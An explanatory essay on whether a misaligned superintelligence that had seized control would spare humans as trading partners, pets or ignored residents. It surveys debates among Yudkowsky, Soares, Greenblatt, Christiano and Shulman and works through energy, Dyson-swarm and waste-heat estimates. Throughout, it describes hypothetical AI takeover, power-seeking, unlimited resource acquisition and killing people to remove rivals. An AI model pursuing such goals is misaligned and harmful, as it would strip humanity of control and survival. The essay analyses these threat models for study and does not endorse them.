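# Whether a superintelligence would keep humans around as trading partners, pets or neglected residents

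## The question and the ideas behind it

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humanity as a whole at nearly every task. Several companies say they are trying to build one. Researchers disagree about what would happen to people if one effectively controlled the Earth and its developers had failed to make it serve human interests. Some expect it to kill everyone, probably as a side effect of other projects. Others think it would leave people alive because it would trade with them, ignore them as people ignore ants and bacteria, or value human culture as knowledge.

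The disagreement is about an AI that can already do as it likes and that nobody has successfully built to look after people. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and a reader may well think that engineers will prevent the second. If both hold, armies, courts and off-switches no longer protect anyone, so people survive only if the AI has its own reasons to keep them alive, or if some other powerful party has reasons to pay it to do so.

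### Terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary in strictness. *The Problem*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a stricter test: the AI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. The difference matters for trade because an AI that could outperform any one person, but not the combined effort of humankind, would still need people for many things. An AI that passed the stricter test would not, so the case for trade would have to rest on something other than humans being better at some task.

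A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ seriously from what its developers intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that looser definitions would include an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, even though it would pose hardly any danger.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with people that the AIs largely keep. People who gave up power in such a deal would still have what they received in return. After a takeover, the AIs could take anything people still had.

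Indifference is an extreme position, since it means giving no weight at all, for or against, to whether people live. An AI that hated people would not be indifferent, and neither would one willing to use a trillionth of its resources to spare them. A misaligned AI could be any of the three, and much of the disagreement is about which one it would be.

### The hopes

Some people hope a superintelligence would trade with humans because we can do or make things it would find worth trading for. The usual reply is that we do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks ants could do plenty of jobs worth a little sugar to us, and that we don't trade with them because we cannot tell them what we want. People and AIs can talk to each other, so they would not face that obstacle.

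The hope that a superintelligence would ignore humans rests on the size of the universe. Most of the solar system's energy and matter is beyond Earth, so a superintelligence might use that instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) attributes this argument to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and rejects it.

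*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, urges it to keep its options open because it will know far more later than it does now, and because sparing the biosphere may take fewer resources than destroying it and resurrecting it afterwards.

A superintelligence might also keep people as pets because it liked having them. Horses are the usual precedent. The horse population collapsed once cars arrived, but Nate Soares grants in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that some horses outlasted their economic use because some people enjoy having them around.

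### Goals and resources

These hopes appeal to different motives. A thing has final value to an agent that wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value to an agent that wants it as a means to something else. A farmer may keep a sheepdog because it brings in the sheep, or because he loves it. If a quad bike later does the job better, he loses his reason to keep a dog that was only useful, but not one he loves. The hope of being kept for trade depends on instrumental value, as do most versions of the hope of being kept for knowledge. The hope of being kept as pets depends on final value. The hope of being ignored requires neither, only that people not be in the way.

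In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligence would not necessarily value people for their own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A satnav can plot the fastest route to a hospital or a casino, and making it better at finding routes doesn't make hospitals a more likely destination. Bostrom's examples are minds that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi.

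Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection is that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act well. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist and fully grasping them is enough to motivate an agent, the agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp them.

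The thesis concerns what could exist and leaves open which goals developers will actually produce. Language models provide some evidence on that question. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was not the best model available, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. MIRI's researchers reply to such results that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. They are right that a polite reply from a chatbot with no power settles little about a superintelligence, but it does count against the old picture of an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally.

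Instrumental convergence is the claim that even if final goals can vary widely, we can predict some things about a mind without knowing its goals, because many different goals call for the same means. For example, a person who wants to sail round the world and a person who wants to endow a chapel both have a use for more money. Bostrom lists five such means for an AI: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology, and acquiring resources.

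An AI's demand for resources bears most directly on human survival, and modest goals would not obviously limit it. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count and the quality of each clip, and then check again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the AI would have no reason to stop unless there were a better use for the resources. Similarly, an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build defences and computers for planning. Even without malice, an AI could have reason to act against people, because they occupy land, absorb sunlight, consist of usable matter and might build a rival AI.

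Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but disputes that catastrophe follows. He remarks that money would be useful for many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. On his view, to show that AIs will permanently disempower humanity, one has to show that they lack such scruples and would pursue power to that extreme, accepting the consequences for people.

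That is a good objection to the prediction of a takeover. It is somewhat weaker if a takeover has already happened, since the AI did not hold back from seizing power. But the AI might still have enough scruples to spare the people it disempowered, just as a bank robber may take the money without shooting the guard.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines convergence mathematically. Each possible final outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the agent values it. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can treat these utilities as a random draw that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no range of possible values. A goal is convergent if an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to pursue it. For example, if one path leads only to outcome A and another lets the agent choose between B and C later,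 the second path is better two times in three, because each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. On this approach, having power roughly means having good outcomes within reach whatever one's goals turn out to be.

Tarsney also proves that in many situations no measure of power ranks all of an agent's options unless the observer knows something about the agent's goals. This limit matters less for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case at issue, so the argument for convergence is stronger here than in most situations where people invoke it. The random draw leaves out any effect that training on human writing and human approval might have on an AI's attitude towards people, and the hopeful side relies mostly on that effect.

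### Who disagrees with whom

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky and its president, Soares, claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their argument begins with how developers make AIs. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without knowing what drives have formed inside. Evolution shaped people in a similarly indirect way. It favoured those who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's drives to end up as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. It would then use the world's resources for its own ends, much as people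 cut down orangutans' forests without wishing the animals harm.

The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. It also finds two premises that the book barely defends: nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own, and waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, accepts the first premise outright but was still unsure after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to stop it killing everyone. The premise about side effects is the one that bears on what would happen to people under an AI already in power. The book's fifth chapter,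 *Its Favorite Things*, defends that premise against the hopes that an AI would trade with people or leave them alone. Two of its central replies are that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

Their best-known opponents on this point are Greenblatt, the researcher Carl Shulman, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. They concede a lot. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs with full power had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of the rapid growth of the AIs' factories, power plants and computers. Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks a takeover could easily kill billions. He worries most about wars between AIs and about weaker AIs that kill to win.

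They reject the inference that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to people. Christiano argues that preferences form messily and that there are many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Because sparing people would use so few of its resources, that might be enough. Soares answers that he was explaining only why a wholly indifferent AI would kill people. The two sides mainly disagree about his further claim that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

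Economists and lawyers who write on trade with AI ask whether comparative advantage, which can make trade worthwhile even for a party that is worse at everything, would still hold between people and AIs. They also ask whether property and contract could make peaceful exchange a better option than force. They say less about what an AI might feel for people.

### What would count as survival

"Keeping people around" could mean different things. At best, free people go on living on an intact Earth. An AI might instead confine them to a reserve, which could be a comfortable habitat or a shelter on a planet whose oceans it had boiled away. It might alter people's bodies or desires to suit its preferences. It might turn them into uploads, minds copied from the brain and run on a computer. Or it might keep only records of people, such as stored brain scans.

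Whether Greenblatt counts someone as alive depends largely on consent. People in a shelter count as alive, as do uploads who agreed to the change or would be content with it on reflection. A person whom the AI rewires, without informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences counts as dead.

Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he refuses to call the result survival if the AI maintains an optimised copy. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but might also end the suffering of wild animals, and so preserve something quite unlike the nature they began with. He also thinks it plausible that an AI would store brain scans and sell them to aliens, but he regards this as an exotic afterlife. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, he and Yudkowsky describe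 a scenario that most people would hesitate to call being spared, in which an AI digitises everyone and leaves them alone in a simulation, where the first to master the environment become dictators until the stars die out.

Shulman objected that this way of talking could mislead. He wrote that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies, so a writer who mainly fears losing the galaxies should be careful about saying that everyone will die. Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" and mean only that humanity will be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thinks that outcome is improbable.

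Both sides agree that the future could go badly even if humans survive. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard a happy human terrarium in an otherwise wasted universe as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the future much worse even if nobody dies. Greenblatt also thinks an AI would need more resources to preserve the Earth than to keep human bodies alive, and fewer still to keep only uploaded minds. An AI with a very weak motive to spare people might therefore keep only the uploads.

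## Being ignored, as people ignore ants and bacteria

An AI might leave people alive without caring whether they lived, because getting rid of them would be too much trouble. People treat ants in roughly this way. Anyone can outwit an ant colony, yet ants are everywhere. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimate in *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022) that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or two and a half million for each living person, and that they outweigh all the world's wild birds and mammals combined. Bacteria are even more numerous, and most people never think about the ones in their garden soil.

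### The case for benign neglect

The novelist Tracy Atkins, in *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* (2012), complained that people discussed friendly AI and hostile AI at length but hardly ever an AI that took no interest in them. He thought both discussions were conceited. People, he pointed out, don't fight ant colonies or help them build better mounds. Someone who woke up next to an anthill would move away, and an AI might do the same on finding itself next to us. Atkins suspected that an AI's interest in people would shrink as the gap in intelligence grew, so even one that started out friendly or hostile might become indifferent.

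The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another and to largely ignore humans. In an interview with the consultancy BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that we care most about those who share our goals, because we can work with them or compete against them. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He adds that being smarter than ants does not lead us to kill them, and that all the ants together still weigh about as much as all the people. Schultheiss and colleagues later estimated that ants weigh only about a fifth as much as people, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

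Schmidhuber also thinks AIs would have little reason to stay on Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said most resources are in space, not in "our thin film of biosphere". In remarks quoted in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017), he expected AIs to colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years. The physicist Frank Tipler, in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), predicts more emphatically that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back." He sees nothing for humans and AIs to fight over, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs would have the whole universe.

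The blog post *when machines won't need us anymore*, from World of Weird Things (2025), imagines an AI that wakes up, finds people about as important as ants, and withdraws into a virtual universe of its own making. The blogger thinks this may be the most likely outcome.

None of these scenarios requires the AI to be kind. Killing eight billion people would take some effort, and the AI would gain some land and matter on one of the solar system's eight planets. An AI that compared the two might never bother. It might also do less accidental damage than we do, because better tools can be more precise.

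The prediction that AIs would leave is the weakest part of the case. Tipler compares their departure to our own from the East African Rift Valley, which he calls a terrible desert that nobody wants to return to. But only some of our ancestors left, and millions of people live and farm there today. Tipler also thinks AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart. He expects them to be peaceful and so does not fear them, but peaceful AIs could still do damage by mining. Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere.

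Retreating into a virtual universe has the same problem, since that universe would run on physical computers. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that our ancestors evolved above ground and had no special interest in what lay a hundred metres down, but we dug giant pit mines anyway because we wanted things made of metal.

If the AI would probably stay, at least in part, people would live alongside it while it worked, as ants live alongside us. So it matters why ants do so well.

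### Why ants survive

Some of what looks like human tolerance of small creatures is a failure to get rid of them. Ants are very hard to eliminate because they are small, breed fast and live out of sight. From the late 1950s, the United States government treated millions of acres of the South with insecticide to wipe out the red imported fire ant, but it kept spreading. Bacteria are even harder to eliminate. The only human disease that medicine has eradicated, smallpox, was caused by a virus rather than a bacterium.

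People would be a much easier target than ants or bacteria. We are large, we gather in cities, and we take well over a decade to mature and have only a few children each. Our intelligence would help us hide, but an AI that had already taken over would presumably be better at finding us than we are at finding ants.

Ants also live where we don't build, and often where we do, since a nest fits under a lawn or in a crack in the pavement. They breathe the same air as people and depend on the same plants, so a planet that people keep fit for themselves will suit most ants. An AI running on computer chips wouldn't need breathable air or crops, so it would lack this reason to preserve them. People also couldn't live in gaps as small as the ones ants use. They need breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures, clean water and a lot of food, most of which comes from open, sunlit land.

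The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, concedes that the analogy breaks down here, because humans and ants both evolved, whereas we create AI. He offers this as a caveat to an argument about how to instruct a superintelligence, but it weakens the argument from neglect more, because that argument depends on a superintelligence and humans wanting the same kind of planet. The difference could also help us if an AI's makers had left it with some concern for people, though it would then not be ignoring us.

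Conitzer's main argument is that a superintelligence would have options people could not imagine, much as ants could never have thought of an anteater farm. If he is right, we could not work out in advance which places an AI would leave alone, so we would not know where to move.

Other small creatures do well because they are useful to us, as bees and gut bacteria are. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* suggests that an AI might keep people in a similar arrangement, resembling domestication, and Grace thinks even ants would be useful if we could talk to them. Hoping to be useful is different from hoping to be ignored, though, because a farmer looks after his bees.

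### What happened to larger animals

People are more like large mammals than ants in size and rate of breeding. Biologists often class animals over about 45 kilograms as megafauna, which includes most human adults. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living megafauna species to reconstruct past changes in their populations. Numbers had fallen in 91% of the species, with the largest animals declining most, and the timing fitted the spread of humans better than it fitted changes in climate. The researchers estimate that the total number and weight of megafauna fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

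All 139 of those species survived. If people survived on the same terms, between about 400 and 650 million of us would be left.

Farming has since filled much of the space. According to *Circling the drain*, the world's vertebrates, not counting birds, amphibians and seals, weighed about 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, before farming began, and 1,850 million tons in 2015. By then domesticated animals made up 76% of the weight, people 23%, and wild animals about 1%.

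Kenya's rangelands have lost much of their wildlife, mostly without anyone intending it. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* records that 18 common wild species declined there by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while the number of sheep and goats rose by 76%. Impala and warthogs were among the species that fell by more than 70%. The two trends alone don't prove that livestock displaced the wildlife, but the herders wanted more goats and had no campaign against the impala.

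*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* reports a similar result for a dry forest region of Brazil. The researchers estimated which medium-sized and large mammals should live at each of 73 sites and compared them with those that still did. The average site had lost 77% of its species' combined body weight, mostly because the big species had gone. The sites that had kept the most were in protected areas, where people had decided to look after the animals rather than ignore them.

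Outright extinction is much rarer, and here the hopeful side has better evidence. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, that have died out since 1500. That is 0.45% of the genera that conservationists have assessed. The losses include 1.6% of mammal genera, 1.6% of bird genera and 0.16% of the assessed insect genera, and the rate peaked more than a century ago. Conservationists have assessed only 3% of the genera of insects and their relatives, so many losses may have gone unnoticed. But across animal classes, Wiens and Saban found no significant link between how thoroughly people had assessed a group and how much of it had died out.

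These figures can be consistent with the usual talk of a mass extinction. *Gaps in trait data and conservation impediments from the Raunkiæran shortfall* cites estimates that species are dying out at least 100 to 1,000 times faster than the natural background rate. That rate is very low, so a huge multiple of it can still be a small share of all species over five centuries, and a genus dies out only when its last species does.

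At face value, then, a mammal genus had a better than 98% chance of surviving five centuries of human expansion. This is evidence that humans could survive being neglected, and anyone who thinks a powerful, indifferent species or machine always exterminates weaker ones has to explain it. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because people relied on muscle, sail and steam for most of those centuries, and in the last of them they also passed laws to protect wildlife. An AI expanding its industry across the planet would have far greater means and, if it were indifferent, no such laws.

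Of the genera that did die out, 76% lived only on islands. Islands make up 6.7% of the Earth's land but account for about 70% of documented species extinctions since 1500, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. A species confined to an island has a small range and nowhere else to go. Wiens and Saban note that the main cause of extinction on islands was invasive species, such as the rats that sailors carried without meaning to harm the local birds. On the mainland, hunting and habitat loss mattered at least as much as invasive species. Most hunters wanted meat, skins or feathers and had no interest in wiping out a species. There were exceptions, such as in Tasmania, where the government paid bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep.

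Humanity has a whole planet and eight billion members, much more than most island birds had, but Earth would still be a small island to an AI spreading through the solar system. Tipler argues that AIs would have no reason to fight us because we live only in a thin shell of oxygen. But since we depend on that shell, we could not move out of their way.

### When removal becomes cheap

Some pests have survived only because nobody had a practical way to remove them. A technique called a gene drive may soon change that for certain mosquitoes.

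Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is engineered DNA that cuts the carrier's matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the carrier's offspring then inherit the drive, so it can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a gene drive that disrupts the *doublesex* gene in *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. Females with two copies of the disrupted gene cannot bite or lay eggs. When the team added carriers to caged populations, the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations and the populations collapsed.

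As of 2025 nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria, a research consortium working towards a release in Africa, had to stop its work in Burkina Faso that August on the government's orders.

Insecticide has to reach each mosquito, but a gene drive needs only some carriers, because the mosquitoes spread it by mating. Fast breeding used to protect the species, but with a gene drive it speeds up the species' collapse. So being hard to remove protects a creature only until someone finds an easier method, and a superintelligence would be good at finding one.

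Mosquitoes spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, so people have a strong reason to eliminate them rather than ignore them. An indifferent AI would also need a reason to remove people, but if removing them were easy enough, a slight reason would do, such as the chance that they would build a rival AI. Much of the hesitation over using gene drives against mosquitoes comes from concerns about ecosystems and the consent of people living near a release, which an indifferent AI would not share.

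Ants show that a powerful species can live beside a weak one for a very long time without caring about it. But people choose ants as the example because ants are everywhere. A visitor to Mauritius in 1700 might have chosen the dodo, which sailors and the animals they brought had wiped out a few decades earlier without planning to. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* uses ants as a warning, describing engineers who build a dam and flood an anthill without noticing it. Ants as a group survive such floods because most of them live somewhere else, whereas every human being lives on the Earth or depends on supplies from it.

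## Why an indifferent superintelligence might still destroy the human habitat

Soares and Yudkowsky think a superintelligence could wipe out humans without hostility, as sailors wiped out the dodo. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers only a wholly indifferent AI, which would give up nothing to keep people alive. Such an AI would destroy something people depend on if it gained even slightly by doing so.

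Soares thinks the size of the universe wouldn't protect the Earth, because an AI could use the Earth as well as everything else. It would leave the Earth alone only if using the planet took more resources than it provided.

### Burning the biosphere

Living things store energy that can be released by burning them. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day, though he warned that he hadn't done the calculation in years.

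Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that life on land contains about 470 billion tonnes of carbon. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, count each tonne as about 35 billion joules of energy. Spread evenly over the land, this energy comes to roughly 110 million joules per square metre. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 watts per square metre over the globe and over day and night, or 29 million joules a day. Life on land therefore holds about four times the energy of a day's sunlight, rather than Soares's ten. Including the oceans, which hold very little living matter, lowers the ratio to about 1.3. A rainforest holds several times as much carbon as average land, so Soares's figure would be about right or even too low there.

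The biosphere stores about 1.9 × 10²² joules, enough to run human civilisation at its present rate of energy use for about 30 years. An AI that had just taken over, with an industry no bigger than ours, might therefore find that energy well worth having. But the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it takes only about 50 millionths of a second to emit as much energy as the biosphere stores.

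Nuclear fuel is a better energy source than the biosphere. Schramski and colleagues estimate that Earth's recoverable supply holds about 500 × 10²¹ joules, some 26 times as much. This is a problem for Soares, who asks only whether the biosphere contains more energy than harvesting it would take. Machines that are felling trees can't build reactors at the same time, so the harvest would also have to beat the best other use of the machines. It might not do so while the AI was short of machines, and once the AI had machines to spare, the gain would be trivial.

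A wholly indifferent AI would still take a trivial gain, and Soares thinks a small gain early on could matter. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that left sooner would reach more of them. In *Transcript* (2023), a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky gives the same reason why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth and let us be. It could start colonising space slightly earlier if it first used up the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface.

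The main danger to humans from an indifferent superintelligence is that it might destroy the rest of the biosphere, which they depend on for food. Yudkowsky's best-known remark on the subject, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else, is a little misleading because human bodies would be of so little use. They contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, or one part in 9,000 of the biosphere's carbon, and burning them all would power present-day civilisation for little more than a day. An AI would be unlikely to hunt people down for that.

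### Capturing the Sun's light

An AI that wanted much more energy would turn to the Sun. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors, and that astronomers could find such civilisations by looking for the collectors' heat. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) recounts that he imagined spreading the mass of Jupiter over a shell two or three metres thick, which would absorb the starlight and give off infrared. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that a solid shell would be unstable and liable to buckle. A workable version would be a swarm of separate collectors, each in its own orbit.

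If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than we do, they would block our daylight unless the AI left a gap. The gap would need to let through the Earth's share of the Sun's light, which is about one part in 2.2 billion. The Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and catches light on a disc of area πR². By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is our distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Dividing the first area by the second gives (R/2d)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

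In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he will not send you $77 merely because he can afford it. Even if he gave money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after a couple of billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

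Commenters on the post objected to the example. One pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. Another noted that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a present. Both objections are fair if the AI has some generosity or some respect for what belongs to others. But an AI with neither wouldn't set anything aside for people, and Yudkowsky meant the comparison to show only that wealthy owners don't give things away unless they want to.

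He adds that an AI that wanted to keep us would hardly need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food the ordinary way takes far more light than that, since crops store only a small part of what they receive, but the Earth's sunlight has been enough so far. Keeping humans alive would therefore take a tiny share of the Sun's output, but that doesn't make an AI any more likely to do it.

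Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze once an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson shell. That depends on what the AI did with the energy. If it ran computers inside Earth's orbit, they would give off nearly all the energy as heat, and the Earth would receive roughly its usual share as infrared. The Earth might not freeze solid, but plants can't photosynthesise with infrared. People would lose their crops and, before long, the source of most of their oxygen. If the AI stored the energy or used it to launch spacecraft, the Earth would receive less heat and get much colder.

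A shell outside Earth's orbit would not block our sunlight, but it would warm the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, modelled shells made of solar cells. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, he found that a complete shell would warm the Earth by 140 °C, because it would radiate much of its heat inwards. His compromise was a partial shell a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is. It would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

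So for some designs, sparing the Earth could mean giving up a much larger fraction of the Sun's power than Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that kept to Peters' compromise would give up most of it. An indifferent AI would have no reason to look for a design that gave up less. One that cared about the Earth at all could consider an inner shell with a gap that followed us round the Sun, although Peters found that solar cells so close in would run too hot to work well.

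Even Peters' partial shell needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, over 50 times the mass of the whole asteroid belt. That much silicon would have to come from planets or large moons, so people who expect an AI to mine only asteroids are picturing a much smaller project. Mercury would be the natural place to begin because it is closer to the Sun and easier to lift material from. But an AI that kept building would have reason to move on to the other rocky planets, and Earth holds about half the mass of all four.

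### Waste heat and pollution

An AI wouldn't need to get as far as the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable. Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, called damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation both much more important than the Dyson shell and much easier to believe in. I share his view in one respect that requires no speculation about engineering: 

all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever they are for and however cleanly the AI generates it.

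Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much the heat would matter. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it warms until it gives off as much as it takes in. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If machines add Q watts per square metre, their formula gives an eventual warming of

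ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

Q is now only about 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, but it grows with energy use. Balbi and Lingam take three levels of warming from earlier research and use their formula to calculate how much energy use would produce each one.

| Warming | Expected effect | Energy use compared with now | Time to reach it at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year |
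|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 500 times | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,000 times | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 420 years | 12 years |

Growth of 2% a year is about the average since 1800. Nobody knows how fast an AI's industry would grow, and the oceans would delay the warming somewhat. But the last column shows how little time people might have if growth were fast. An AI that had already captured the Sun's output could warm the planet 12 °C by using one part in 18 billion of it on Earth.

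Solar power on the ground would do less harm, because it adds heat only to the extent that dark panels absorb sunlight the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27 °C. It would also leave nowhere to grow food.

An AI would have its own reasons to stop heating the planet at some point, since machines overheat too, but its limit could be higher than ours because computer chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person. The better hope is that it would move its heavy industry into space early on, which depends on how many resources it would need to launch equipment compared with building on the ground.

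Pollution raises the same problem. People limit it largely because they have to breathe the air and drink the water. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) suggests that clean air, clean water and a stable climate might even hinder an AI. Oxygen, for example, corrodes metal. If a Dyson shell cut off Earth's sunlight, people would starve long before they suffocated, because the air holds enough oxygen to last for thousands of years after the last plant died. But an AI that found oxygen a nuisance might remove it.

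Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), doubts that people would die passively as their habitat was destroyed. He expects them to fight back unless the AI had disempowered them completely and almost at once, so he thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. If an AI already has effective control, resistance is unlikely to save the climate but could give the AI a reason to kill people on purpose.

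### Removing possible rivals

Soares thinks a superintelligence might kill humans solely to stop them from building another one, which could be a match for it even if humanity is not. The AI could instead make everything it built strong enough to withstand a rival, or monitor everyone despite their attempts to evade it, but Soares expects it to find killing them easier.

Shulman replied that guarding people would take very few resources. An AI society would already have capable robots and secure computers everywhere, and it could assign several superintelligent police officers to each person by copying what it had. He reckons that the energy needed to run them would not be large compared with what people's own bodies use. If each person had ten guards, and each guard used as much power as a human body, the whole force would need 8 terawatts, less than half of what civilisation uses today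 and about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

Preventing a rival superintelligence might be easier still, because building one requires large industrial facilities. An AI that controlled the chip factories and large computing centres would have removed most of the danger without monitoring people's homes. The danger would also shrink with time. A rival that appeared in the first month might be a serious opponent, but one that appeared after the AI had spread through the solar system would be too far behind to compete.

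Shulman's reply is a good answer to the claim that an AI would have a strong safety reason to kill people. It is weaker for a wholly indifferent AI, because even easy guarding uses some resources. Such an AI would compare the resources needed to guard people indefinitely with those needed to kill them once, and it would have no reason to favour keeping them.

### Why an AI might never stop expanding

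An AI that was content with a few gigawatts could leave both the Sun and the climate alone. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument depends on the AI continuing to want more, and he gives several reasons to expect that it would.

One reason is commercial. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer or do new engineering, and he doubts that an easygoing mind could do either. His example of tenacity without passion is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings but fights for every pawn. You could write a version that gave away an occasional pawn once a win was certain, but it would be more complicated, because fighting for pawns follows from a general search for winning moves.

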